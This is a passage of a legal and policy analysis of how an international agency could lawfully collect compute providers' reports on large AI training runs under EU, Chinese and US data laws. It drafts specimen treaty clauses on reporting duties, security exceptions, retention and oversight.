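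The agency can also ask only about patterns it has already thought of, and each question reveals to the provider, and perhaps to the provider's government, which company is under suspicion. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect most customers' privacy, but a provider that hosts only part of a training run may see nothing suspicious.

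### Sending only national totals

Each government could send the agency one figure, such as the total number of operations in all reportable training runs that year. A total covering 200 companies' runs would not normally be personal data, so the GDPR's transfer rules would not apply. The Data Security Program does not cover such a total either.

Totals can still reveal individual entries if someone can subtract one from another. In an example from the EDPB's draft, which the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026) summarises, six engineers earn a total of €550,000 and five of them earn a total of €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. If Germany published one total for the whole country and another that left out a state with only one large training run, a competitor could similarly work out the size of that run. This would usually expose a company's trade secret rather than anyone's personal data.

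In China, the national total, like the full set of forms, could be core data, so realistically only the government could release it.

The agency would no longer see any customers or separate runs. It could compare the total with the country's electricity use. Wasil and colleagues mention that economists have used energy figures in a similar way to question China's reported growth, but they warn that such estimates may reveal only large violations. If a country leaves out one of 200 equal-sized runs, its total falls by 0.5%, which is probably far too little for the agency to notice.

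### The options under each legal system

"Free" means the sender needs no approval or special ground for the transfer. "Conditional" means the sender can transfer the data once it meets the condition given.

| What the agency receives | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full form from the provider | Conditional: approved contract with the agency | Conditional: CAC approval for Part B | Free: few names, no payment |
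| Part B only | Free: no personal data | Conditional: CAC approval | Free: no personal data |
| Full form with codes for names | Conditional: codes for people are still personal data for the provider | Conditional: Part B unchanged | Free: few people, no payment |
| Full form through a national authority | Conditional: agreement between public bodies | Conditional: government must release the file | Free: official business |
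| Answers to questions about companies | Free: no personal data | Conditional: each answer may need approval | Free: no personal data |
| National totals | Free: no personal data | Conditional: government must release a figure that may be core data | Free: no personal data |

No cell is marked "blocked", because each restriction has some approval or legal ground that could lift it. Particular reports could still be blocked. If the agency refused to sign a contract, the German provider would have no secure legal ground for routinely sending names. If a Chinese military institute had classified its training run, the provider could not report the run unless the authorities declassified it.

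### A run split across three countries

Suppose the customer splits the specimen run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations equally among a German, a Chinese and an American provider. Each hosts about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, on roughly 16,700 chips for 90 days, so if the reporting threshold is 10²⁶, none of them files a report.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ produces three reports. But if each country uses its own codes, the customer might be DE-417 on the German form, CN-082 on the Chinese form and US-365 on the American form. To the agency, these would look like three customers, each with a run half the size of the old threshold. With 200 forms from each country, there are 200 × 200 × 200 = 8 million ways to pick one from each. Matching dates or purposes would narrow the search, but the customer could stagger the work or describe it differently to each provider.

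| Threshold | Customer codes | Reports filed | What the agency can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | National or shared | 0 | Nothing |
| 10²⁵ | National | 3 | Three customers with about 5 × 10²⁵ each |
| 10²⁵ | Shared | 3 | One customer with about 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

The agency therefore needs both a lower threshold and a shared code. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 10²² operations, but even then the agency could not add up the three parts unless it could tell that they belonged together. A very low threshold would also cover sole traders, and so bring in more personal data.

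Heim and colleagues are more optimistic about thresholds. They argue that a new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold were just above current models, a developer would have to split the next generation's training among more than ten providers to stay below it. The specimen run is only 1.6 times the higher threshold, so two providers would be enough to avoid a report. At 10²⁵ the customer would need 16, which would be much harder to arrange. A lower threshold therefore makes it harder to avoid reports altogether, but it does not link the reports that providers do file to one another.

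Splitting the run also makes it harder for each provider to recognise it as AI training. According to Ansari, software that identifies AI training becomes less accurate when the training is spread over several providers.

### A shared code for companies

With a shared code, all three forms would carry the same identifier, for example C-1093, and the agency could add the three figures of 5 × 10²⁵ together without knowing the names of the contact or the owners. It could ask for the company's name only if the total crossed a threshold.

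A code for a company raises fewer privacy questions because information about a company is usually not personal data, even when the agency knows which company it is. But a code that followed Anna Keller from one provider to another would be personal data for the agency as well as for the provider. In one of the EDPB's examples, an advertising company uses codes to recognise visitors across several websites without learning their names. The visitors are still identifiable because the company can tell them apart and treat them differently, and the agency would be doing much the same with Keller.

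The distinction is less clear when one person owns the whole business. The customer might rent chips through German, Chinese and American companies, so the shared code would have to cover their whole group. If Keller owned all three companies directly, the group's code would almost be a code for her.

Somebody also has to establish that the three companies belong to the same group. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that buyers often hide their ownership behind shell companies. National authorities could check who owns the companies and assign the code, so that most owners' names stayed in their own country. The authorities might still have to exchange names when a group had companies in more than one country, and those exchanges would need their own legal grounds.

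Providers could try to compare customer records with each other instead. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested that they share information to spot a customer splitting purchases of computing power among them, as banks share information about suspicious payments. But if a German provider sent customers' names to a Chinese one, it would need a legal ground for that transfer too. Heim and colleagues add that competitors who share details of customers' training runs may run into antitrust law.

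Even with a shared code, a government could withhold or edit reports. If one country withheld reports on its third of the specimen run, the agency would still count about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the higher threshold. If the customer had placed half the run in that country, the agency would count only about 7.8 × 10²⁵, below that threshold.

The agency could work with much less than the rest of Part B. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total operations to the US government twice a year. A similar report to the agency could contain only the company code, the period and the total operations. A German or American provider could normally send it freely. It would leave out the site and the chip type, which Chinese officials might otherwise remove.

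The total would still be a problem in China because it would probably count as an operating statistic under the telecoms guide, and because the agency could use a shared code to work out how much computing power a leading Chinese developer used worldwide. If the CAC refused to release the total, the agency could not calculate how much computing power the whole training run used.

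## Treaty clauses that authorise the transfer

Even a minimal report may need the CAC's approval, and a German provider still needs a ground for transfer before it names a company's owners. Governments could remove most of these obstacles in the treaty that creates the agency, but only if the treaty specifies exactly what a provider may send. Treaties on sharing information often leave each country's data laws in place instead, as the recent UN Convention against Cybercrime does.

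### How the UN cybercrime convention treats personal data

The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024. It requires states to criminalise acts such as online fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), it is the first UN criminal-justice treaty with an article on protecting personal data. That article, number 36 in the text published by the Council of the European Union, sets these rules:

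- A state transfers personal data in accordance with its own law and its international obligations. It need not transfer data that its data-protection law does not let it provide, though it may set conditions that would make the transfer lawful.
- The states that receive personal data must protect it with effective and appropriate safeguards.
- A state that wants to pass the data to another country or an international organisation must first get permission from the state that sent it.

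If the agency's treaty copied this article, Germany would have to send names only where the GDPR already allowed it, and China only where its Personal Information Protection Law did. The article does not cover Part B of the specimen form, which contains little personal data, but another provision would. It allows a state to refuse legal assistance that is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests", as the European Commission explains. A Chinese official could easily apply the last phrase to the location of 50,000 advanced chips.

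Governments also could not use the convention itself to collect compute reports, because renting chips is not a crime. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2307* (2025), the convention applies only to specific criminal investigations and proceedings, and to evidence of serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

States accept such wording because they can join without changing their data laws or trusting every other member. The EDPS's *International cooperation to fight crime should respect EU fundamental rights guarantees* (2025) welcomed the right to refuse transfers and pointed to the very different legal systems of UN members. The list of crimes may also grow. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), China has proposed a protocol that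 would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI, and Russia's draft covers extremism. A European government will want to be able to withhold data from prosecutors of such offences.

A right to refuse does less damage in criminal cooperation than it would in a reporting system. Police request evidence case by case, so a refusal usually affects one investigation. In a reporting system, one government's refusal can hide a training run split across several countries, even if the other governments have reported their parts correctly.

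Article 31 of the convention requires states to empower their courts or other authorities to order the release of bank records when tracing the proceeds of crime, and bars them from refusing on the ground of bank secrecy. A compute treaty would need a similar clause to override data-export laws.

Although the convention includes a generous right to refuse, it is far from taking effect. It needs 40 ratifications and had three on 4 December 2026. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) lists 96 signatories as of that date. The dates below come from the entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

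| Party | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, EU, United Kingdom, France, Brazil, Australia | 25 October 2025 | No |
| Germany | 1 June 2026 | No |
| Canada | 16 July 2026 | No |
| India | 25 September 2026 | No |
| Qatar | 25 October 2025 | 4 February 2026 |
| Azerbaijan | 25 October 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Vietnam | 25 October 2025 | 17 April 2026 |
| United States | No | No |

After the signing ceremony, the US State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the treaty. Russia's government planned to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’*.

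### A national duty to report

The specimen clauses below are illustrations, and no government has proposed them. The first obliges states to legislate:

> Each Party shall by national law require every company that operates computing capacity in its territory, for customers or for itself, to report each training run above the threshold to the Agency. The Party shall bring that law into force before it ratifies this Treaty.

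A national law would give the German provider its lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. In China, such a law would create the statutory duty that lets a provider export names without each person's consent. The words "or for itself" cover developers that own their data centres.

This clause binds governments, not companies. If a government ratified the treaty but passed no law, it would break its promise to the other members, and its providers would still have no legal duty to report. This happened in the United States with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which companies' declarations go through national authorities to an international organisation in The Hague. The United States ratified in April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998, and the Commerce Department published its reporting rules at the end of 1999. China, by contrast, issued its regulation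 on controlled chemicals in December 1995, before it ratified. The specimen clause avoids this gap by requiring governments to pass the law before they ratify, although this would probably delay some ratifications.

### Standing approval for a fixed list of fields

A duty to report does not by itself give a Chinese provider permission to export important data. Two further clauses would provide it:

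> By ratifying this Treaty, each Party approves every report that complies with the Schedule. A provider needs no further consent, licence or security assessment from that Party before it sends the report to the Agency.

> A report shall contain only the fields listed in the Schedule. Each Party authorises the export of those fields, whether the Agency reads a report alone or combines it with others.

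The first clause mainly addresses China's blocking provisions, which require official approval but do not expressly require a separate decision for each disclosure. China's agreement with the American audit inspectors shows that it can approve a whole programme. The clause would also replace the CAC's assessment if Chinese law gave it that effect.

In the EU, approval for the transfer would have to come from a treaty that the EU itself concludes and that gives enough protection to the people named in the reports. National governments cannot give this approval on behalf of data-protection authorities, which are independent, and a German minister's consent would not be a ground for transfer under the GDPR.

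The schedule specifies in advance which fields are important data. Its last words cover aggregation, because Chinese officials might otherwise clear a single report and later decide that 200 of them together were core data. Under Article 45 of the Data Security Law (National People's Congress English version), a company that breaks the core-data rules and endangers national security or sovereignty can be fined 2 million to 10 million yuan.

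The schedule could look like this:

| Field | When the provider sends it |
|---|---|
| Shared company code, reporting period, total operations | In every report |
| Site, chip type and number | If the agency gives reasons for asking |
| Company's legal name, beneficial owners | If the agency gives reasons for asking |
| Contact details, payment reference, login IP addresses | Never |
| Stated purpose in the customer's own words | Never |

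Leaving out free text removes the risk that a stated purpose will identify an individual researcher. A fixed list also fits the US exemption for international agreements, which covers only what the agreement provides for.

The schedule could not authorise the export of state secrets, because Article 53 of China's Data Security Law leaves them to separate legislation. The schedule would also be hard to change. If the agency's members could add a field by majority vote, a government might end up approving the export of data it had never considered. It would be safer for a new field to apply to a country only after that country accepts it. The Council could authorise the Commission in advance to accept such changes on the EU's behalf, under Article 218(7) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

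The treaty itself should set the voting rules. Anjum and Abdalla report that in January 2026 states failed to agree on rules of procedure for the cybercrime convention's governing conference, mainly because they disagreed about the role of non-governmental groups.

### A statement of public interest

> The Parties recognise that detecting undeclared training runs is an important public interest of each Party, and that regular reports are necessary to protect it.

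This clause would help a European provider rely on the GDPR's public-interest exception when the agency asks who owns a particular company. It would also support the national reporting law. The clause should be in the body of the treaty, since a preamble normally creates no obligations.

Courts would still decide for themselves whether the reports were necessary. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice accepted that fighting terrorism could justify even serious interference with privacy, but found that parts of a draft agreement on sending airline passengers' data to Canada went further than necessary. The words "regular reports are necessary" are therefore the weakest part of the specimen clause. Governments would need evidence to support them, such as a worked example of a split run that occasional requests would miss. The EDPB might also continue to oppose using the exception for systematic transfers.

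### A rule for conflicting laws

> No law of a Party on confidentiality, data export or disclosure to foreign authorities prevents a provider from sending a report under this Treaty. A provider that sends a report in good faith is not liable for doing so.

This clause is the opposite of Article 36 of the cybercrime convention. It would cover laws the negotiators had overlooked, as well as a customer's claim that the provider had broken a confidentiality agreement. In the United States, if the clause had the force of a statute, it would lift the Stored Communications Act's limits on giving records to the Commerce Department.

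The rule could not bind countries outside the treaty. If a German provider kept some of its records in India and India had not joined, Indian law would still apply to those records. The rule also protects only reporting to the agency, so the agency could not rely on it to justify passing the report to a member government.

The effect of a treaty clause authorising the transfer inside each member country depends on that country's constitution. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. But a provider facing a fine needs a rule that domestic courts and regulators will apply, and a treaty does not automatically create one.

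### Why signing is not enough

Signing a treaty usually shows that a government intends to join it. Until the government ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it will not, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to carry out the treaty's main duties. Canada declined to sign the cybercrime convention at the 2025 ceremony, then signed in July 2026. Geist (2026), in *A Surveillance Treaty in Disguise*, criticised the decision to sign but noted that only ratification would create binding obligations. If Germany, China and the United States signed the compute treaty but did not ratify it, none of the specimen clauses would help their providers.

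Ratification may not be enough to authorise a transfer either. When Vietnam ratified the cybercrime convention, it declared the provisions "non-self-executing", meaning they do not apply directly as domestic law. According to Verdragenbank, Vietnam will implement them under its own constitution and laws, on the basis of agreements with other states and reciprocity. A Vietnamese company therefore could not rely on the convention alone.

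### Effect in the EU

The EU joins treaties under Article 218 TFEU. The Council authorises negotiations, authorises signature, and then adopts a decision concluding the treaty. The European Parliament must consent before that decision is adopted if the treaty covers a field, such as data protection, in which Parliament and the Council normally legislate jointly.

The EU can take years to ratify a treaty. The Council authorised negotiations on the cybercrime convention in May 2022 and signature in October 2025, "subject to the conclusion" of the convention. A draft of the final decision by the Council of the European Union (2025) refers to Parliament's consent but leaves the date of that consent blank, and the EU had still not ratified the convention in late 2026.

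Germany probably could not agree to the data clauses on its own. The European Commission argues that the cybercrime convention's data-protection article falls within the EU's exclusive competence, because EU rules already cover most of the subject and the convention could affect them. The same reasoning would apply to a clause on sending customers' names to the agency. If Germany did join alone, its ratifying law would rank below the GDPR and could not override it. The EU and its member states would therefore probably join together, as they are doing with the cybercrime convention.

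Article 216 TFEU makes treaties that the EU concludes binding on its institutions and member states. The Court of Justice ranks these treaties above regulations, including the GDPR. A provider could rely on a treaty clause in a German court if the clause was clear and unconditional. This is a reason to write "a provider needs no further consent" rather than "the Parties shall endeavour to facilitate reporting".

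The EU has already used a treaty to authorise private companies to send personal data to a foreign authority. Under its 2012 agreement with the United States, airlines give passengers' data to the Department of Homeland Security, and Article 19 deems the department's protection of that data adequate. A similar clause for the agency would avoid the wait for an adequacy decision and the rule that only public bodies can rely on agreements between public bodies to export data.

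But the Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above treaties that the EU concludes. The Court applied the Charter to the draft agreement with Canada and ruled that the EU could not conclude it in that form. The draft would have let the Canadian authorities keep all passengers' data for five years. The Court held that they could not generally keep the data of people who had already left Canada and posed no known risk. Compute reports involve far fewer people, but the agency would also want to keep old reports, including those about customers it did not suspect.

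A member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court for such an opinion before the EU concludes a treaty. In the Canadian case, the Court answered more than two and a half years after Parliament voted to ask. Asking early would still be better than losing a challenge after providers had begun to report.

### Effect in the United States

An American president can make an international agreement in several ways:

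| Form | Approval | Effect on earlier federal statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Overrides them if it is self-executing |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house of Congress | Overrides them through the statute that approves it |
| Sole executive agreement | President alone | Normally none |

A self-executing treaty has the force of a federal statute without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered a judgment of the International Court of Justice that required the United States to reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals. The Court held that Texas did not have to comply, because the treaties underlying the judgment did not make it enforceable in American courts. It also held that a memorandum from the president could not make the judgment binding on Texas.

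The specimen duty to report would not be self-executing, because under it each country promises to pass a law. The rule for conflicting laws could be self-executing, because it is addressed directly to courts and provides that other laws do not prevent a report. But the Senate often declares that a treaty is not self-executing when it gives its consent, so providers could not rely on the rule being self-executing.

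An executive agreement would be enough to qualify for the Data Security Program's exemption for international agreements (section 202.507). The executive branch could also amend the programme without new legislation because, as the Department of Justice explains, it rests on an executive order under emergency powers. But the president could not use an executive agreement to set aside the Stored Communications Act. Congress would have to legislate for that and for any reporting duty backed by penalties.

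Whichever form the agreement takes, the safest course would be for Congress to pass a reporting statute. Like a treaty, that statute would have to comply with the Constitution. A later Congress could repeal it, which would leave the United States bound by the agreement while its companies no longer had to report.

### Effect in China

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the most important treaties. Under the 1990 law on concluding treaties, these include treaties with provisions that differ from Chinese statutes. The standing approval and the rule for conflicting laws would both differ from the Data Security Law, which has no exception for compute reports.

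China's constitution does not specify whether a ratified treaty prevails over a statute, but some statutes do for the subjects they cover. The Civil Procedure Law gives priority to treaties in cases with a foreign element, except where China has made a reservation. The data laws let companies follow a treaty's export conditions for personal information but not for important data.

A provider could argue that ratification counts as the approval that the blocking provisions require, because the Standing Committee that ratifies treaties also adopted the Data Security Law. The argument is reasonable, but few companies would risk their business licences on it. The State Council could remove the doubt with a regulation that names the approving authority, gives standing approval for the scheduled fields and exempts them from the CAC's assessment. This would not require a new statute for ordinary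 companies, because Article 31 of the Data Security Law leaves the rules on their exports of important data to the CAC and the ministries.

Even then, Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 would bar any application of a treaty that harms China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. Officials could cite it to stop a report even if the compute treaty contained no security exception.

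### The security exception

Since some governments would claim a right to withhold information whatever the treaty said, the drafters can at least limit how they use it:

> A Party may withhold a field from a particular report only if disclosing it would seriously harm the Party's essential security. The Party shall tell the Agency within 14 days which field it has withheld and why. It shall always disclose how many reports it has restricted and their combined operations.

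This would let a government join even if its military rents computing power from commercial providers. It would also cover classified training runs, which the schedule cannot clear.

Depending on its wording, a security exception can cancel the duty to report. Almost any large training run now has some connection with national security, and a government can call a commercial developer strategically important. Under Article XXI of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, no member has to supply information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests". If the compute treaty used those words, each government would largely decide for itself what to report.

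Governments would argue that they cannot join without an exception, and existing treaties support that argument. The cybercrime convention has a broad exception even though it covers only criminal evidence, which is usually less sensitive than a list of a country's largest AI projects. A treaty without an exception might attract only countries with little to report.

Requiring a state to give reasons when it refuses a transfer is a useful but modest compromise. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on France's refusal to give Djibouti a judicial file about the death of a French judge. Their treaty let France refuse if it considered that handing over the file would harm its essential interests, but required it to give reasons. The Court held that France had broken the treaty by not giving them. It treated this finding as a sufficient remedy and did not order France to hand over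 the file.

The cybercrime convention's article on extradition goes a little further. A state must, where appropriate, consult the requesting state before refusing. If it still refuses, it must explain why unless its domestic law or international obligations prevent this. The compute treaty should not copy that exception, because secrecy law would often prevent an explanation. It could instead let a government give its reasons to a few security-cleared officials at the agency.

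There may also be no court to enforce the duty. All three states that have ratified the cybercrime convention opted out of its paragraph on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. It would be more practical to link the exception to Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, so that a country that repeatedly withheld fields without adequate reasons would lose its certification and its access to advanced chips. That would put little pressure on a country that makes its own chips.

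The requirement to disclose combined operations may therefore help the agency more than the duty to give reasons. If a customer places half of the 1.6 × 10²⁶ run in a country that withholds the company code, the agency can link about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations to the customer and sees the same amount, without a code, in the other country's restricted total. It cannot prove that the two amounts belong to the same run, but it knows that together they would cross the 10²⁶ threshold, and it can ask whether they are connected.

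Even with a limit on how many reports it may restrict, a country could restrict many of the most important ones. If the limit were 5% of the specimen's 200 reports, a country could restrict ten a year. Belfield expected only five to ten companies worldwide to train frontier models, each once or twice a year, so ten reports could cover at least half of those runs. The limit would have to apply specifically to the largest runs, which governments would least want to disclose.

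## Treaty clauses that protect the data once the agency holds it

Even if a treaty lets a German provider send a customer's name to the agency, EU judges will examine what the agency may then do with it. Under the Charter of Fundamental Rights, protection must stay "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own after the data leaves the EU, and the treaty may limit privacy only as far as strictly necessary. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied these tests most fully in *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017), which stopped the draft agreement with Canada on air passengers' data.

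### What the Canadian draft provided

Under the draft, signed in June 2014, airlines would send a Canadian authority the reservation record of every passenger flying between the EU and Canada. Each record had 19 headings, including names, payment details, baggage and seat number. Canada could ask for the records up to five times per flight, starting 72 hours before departure. Its computers would compare them with risk criteria and other databases before the passengers landed. Canada would store the records for five years, hiding passengers' names after 30 days and contact details after two years, but officials could uncover both for an investigation.

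The Court upheld much of this. It let Canada collect data on every passenger, including people nobody suspected, because the screening was meant to find people the police did not already know about. Exempting some groups would have shown others how to avoid the screening. The Court also noted that everyone entering Canada must pass border control. It cited 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year, or about one arrest per 157,000 travellers, as evidence that the screening worked.

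A similar argument supports reporting by all compute providers, because a customer could move its training run to any provider exempt from reporting. But renting chips in Frankfurt does not involve crossing a border, so the agency would need to rely more on evidence that the reports detect something.

### Why the draft failed and what replaced it

Canada and the European Union signed a new agreement on 4 October 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union sign agreement to enhance border security* (2024). The Official Journal of the European Union published the text as *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on the transfer and processing* (2025).

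| Subject | The Court's objection to the 2014 draft | The 2024 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Three headings were too vague, including "all available contact information" and free-text remarks | Lists the contact details and whose they are, but keeps some remarks fields |
| Sensitive data, such as religion or health | No solid justification for sending them | Canada must delete them |
| Purposes | Canada could use records to oversee its public administration or obey any court order | Court orders count only in related proceedings or to protect an accused person's rights |
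| Use after entry to Canada | No court or independent body had to approve it first | Prior approval, except in urgent cases or to test and design the screening criteria |
| Storage after departure | Canada kept everyone's records, with or without a sign of risk | Only where objective evidence links the record to terrorism or serious crime |
| Disclosure to other countries | Canada judged for itself whether they protected the data | The country needs a comparable EU agreement or an adequacy decision, except in an imminent threat |
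| Notice | A general notice on a website | Individual written notice once it cannot harm an investigation |
| Oversight | Possibly by a body that took instructions | Independent public authorities |

The new agreement still gives Canada some discretion over how long it keeps passenger records. It defines a passenger's "date of departure" as the last day of the longest stay the law allows, unless Canada can readily find out the real date. Canada may therefore treat a tourist who flew home after a week as if they had stayed for months. Canada also decides whether the evidence justifies keeping a record for longer. The EDPS nevertheless concluded in April 2024 that the agreement had the necessary safeguards, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. The Court has not reviewed the new text.

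The EU completed its side of the ratification on 14 April 2025, according to Wahl's *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement*. That was almost eleven years after the first signature, and Canada still had to ratify. In April 2026 the EU's legal database listed no date of entry into force.

### *Schrems II* and the right to a remedy

The remedy clause in the Canadian draft passed because people of any nationality could go to a Canadian court. An agency with immunity cannot easily offer access to a court. *Schrems II*, the 2020 judgment on transfers to the United States, shows what a substitute would have to achieve.

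Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained that Facebook's Irish company sent his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The Court struck down the adequacy decision because American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective remedy against it. The United States had offered them an ombudsperson, but this official reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection from dismissal and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

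The United States then created a Data Protection Review Court within the executive branch. Its judges come from outside government, and the Attorney General can dismiss them only for cause. In September 2025 the EU's General Court accepted this arrangement in *Latombe v Commission*, and the applicant appealed. The ruling is encouraging for the agency because it suggests that a review body can sit outside the ordinary courts, provided it is independent and its decisions are binding.

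The EDPB sets similar conditions for an international organisation's internal supervisor. The supervisor must take no instructions, have enough staff and money, and be able to make decisions that bind the organisation. Any substitute for a court must give people guarantees essentially equivalent to the rights to an effective remedy and a fair trial in Article 47 of the Charter.

### The Belgian case on tax data

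The Belgian litigation shows that a treaty without adequate safeguards can leave a transfer in doubt for years. Under the US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), foreign banks identify accounts that belong to Americans. Belgian banks report these accounts to the Belgian finance ministry under a 2014 agreement with the United States, and the ministry forwards the data to the American tax authority. The data includes records on "accidental Americans", who have US citizenship, usually by birth, but have lived elsewhere for most of their lives.

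One of them and an association complained, and in May 2023 the Belgian data-protection authority ordered the ministry to stop sending accidental Americans' data. Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers* lists purpose limitation, necessity, proportionality and the GDPR's transfer rules among the grounds. The Market Court in Brussels annulled the order that December because, according to Agence Europe, the authority had not adequately explained why it disagreed with its own inspectors, who had found the transfers lawful.

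The authority reached the same conclusion on 24 April 2025. This time it gave the government a year to bring the system into line with the GDPR, and banned the transfers from 26 April 2026 if it failed to do so (EY's *Belgium exchange of information under FATCA found contrary to GDPR*). The case returned to the Market Court, which decided in December 2025 to send 13 questions to the EU Court of Justice (Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA*, 2025). The Court of Justice is not known to have answered them, and it is unclear whether the ban took effect.

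*Belgian questions on GDPR compliance over bank data transfers to US published* (MLex, 2026) reports that some of the questions concern the Charter and Article 96 of the GDPR. Article 96 keeps agreements from before 24 May 2016 in force if they complied with the EU law of the time, so a compute treaty would be too new to benefit. If Germany concluded such a treaty alone, a German regulator could object to the transfers as the Belgian regulator did, so it matters that the EU joins and that the treaty contains real safeguards.

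### Purposes and fields

The specimen clauses below are also illustrations.

> The Agency shall use reports only to detect undeclared training runs above the threshold, including runs split among providers, and to check that reports are accurate. It shall not use them to enforce export-control, tax or immigration law.

The reference to a threshold matters because the Court accepted Canada's definition of serious crime, which covered offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, partly for its precision. A purpose such as "promoting AI safety" would probably be too vague. The ban on enforcing export controls is mainly meant to reassure China, which would otherwise suspect the agency of helping Washington find Chinese customers of foreign data centres. Washington might resist the ban because it would rule out that help.

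The schedule of fields in the treaty also needs to be more exact than "beneficial owners", which does not specify what the agency may learn about them:

> For each person who owns at least 25% of the customer, the provider shall give the person's full name and country of residence, and nothing else. The Agency shall delete on receipt any information that the Schedule does not list.

At most four people can each own 25% of a company, which is the number in the specimen report. The duty to delete is useful but could not compensate for a vague schedule, because the Court held that the same duty in the Canadian draft did not make up for imprecise headings.

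The EU judges also want somebody independent to check the reasons before an authority uses stored data against a particular person. For the agency, the natural point for this check is when it asks a provider who owns a company:

> The Agency may request owners' names only after the Supervisory Board has approved a reasoned request. In an emergency, the Agency may request them before approval, but shall seek approval within 72 hours.

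### Retention

The end of a training run is like a passenger's departure, because the agency may then have no reason to suspect the customer. But the agency still needs old reports, because a customer can do part of its training this year and part next year. The treaty can reconcile these points by setting different rules for people's names and companies' totals.

> The Agency shall delete owners' names when it closes the inquiry that required them or after two years, whichever comes first. It shall delete all other fields after five years.

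If the agency asks for the owners' names in 5% of the 200 German reports, and each customer has four owners, it receives 40 names a year. Under the two-year limit, it never holds more than 80. If it collected the full specimen form and kept it for five years, it could hold up to 5,000 German names.

Keeping the other fields for five years is still open to challenge when a company has a single owner, because the company's code may then be personal data. The Court accepted five years only for passengers who showed some objective sign of risk. The agency would need evidence of how long customers take to complete a divided training run, and would need to shorten the period if two years would catch nearly all such runs.

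### Passing reports to member governments

> The Agency shall tell every Party whether it has found a breach of this Treaty. It shall not give a Party another Party's reports, or the name of any person in them, without the written consent of the Party that authorised the report.

The EDPB likewise recommends excluding onward transfers as a rule, and allowing exceptions only if the sender agrees and the new recipient accepts the same safeguards. But Germany's consent would not always be enough, because the Court requires the receiving country to have either an equivalent agreement with the EU or an adequacy decision that covers the receiving authority. China has no adequacy decision. The current one for the United States covers companies that join a certification scheme, not the Commerce Department.

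The compute treaty could itself serve as the equivalent agreement if it bound all members to the same safeguards for any names they received. Those safeguards would also have to work in practice, and a European court would probably doubt that they did if the recipient's intelligence services could use the names without independent oversight.

### Logs and breach notices

> The Agency shall record who opened each report, when and why. No member of its staff may alter this record, and the Supervisory Board may inspect it at any time.

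> If a report is lost, or if anyone reads or changes it without permission, the Agency shall tell the Party concerned and the Supervisory Board within 72 hours of finding out. The Agency shall promptly tell the people named in the report if the breach may seriously harm them.

The EU-Canada agreement requires Canada to report significant breaches "promptly" but sets no fixed time limit. The EDPB recommends setting one, and the GDPR's usual limit for telling a regulator is 72 hours. If a rival government copied the locations of every large Chinese training run, notice would not make them secret again, so Beijing would probably care more about where the agency stored the site field than about a breach-notice clause.

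### Immunity and the right to complain

Immunity keeps one member's courts from controlling the work the agency does for all the others, but it would also block Anna Keller's lawsuit if the agency leaked her name. As the ICRC explained to the EDPB, the only data-protection rules anyone can enforce against an organisation with this immunity are its own.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar conflict in *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), in which two men working for the European Space Agency wanted to sue it in a German labour court. The judges accepted the agency's immunity, partly because the men had reasonable alternatives, such as the agency's internal appeals board. An organisation that offers no such alternative is therefore more likely to lose its immunity.

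### Interpol's commission

Interpol, the international police organisation, has used its own supervisory body in place of a national data-protection regulator since the 1980s. It is based in France and has 196 member countries, which exchange information on suspects through its databases. When France passed a data-protection law in 1978, Interpol feared that other countries' police would stop sending it information if a French regulator could inspect its files. In 1982 France and Interpol agreed on an independent supervisory body instead, now called the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files.

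Interpol's General Assembly elects the Commission's seven members. Five sit in the chamber that decides individual requests. Anyone can ask what data Interpol holds about them, or ask for it to be corrected or deleted. Once a request is admissible, the chamber has four months to decide on access and nine months to decide on deletion. Since new rules took effect in March 2017, its decisions have been final and binding on Interpol.

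The Commission receives well over a thousand new requests a year. Many concern red notices, in which one country asks police everywhere to locate and provisionally arrest someone. In recent years Interpol has published more than 10,000 of these annually. Interpol sometimes acts against powerful members. In February 2018, while a Chinese official was its president, it deleted a notice against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist wanted by China.

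Lawyers and campaign groups nevertheless make serious criticisms of the Commission:

- Its members work part-time and meet only a few times a year, so cases often overrun the deadlines.
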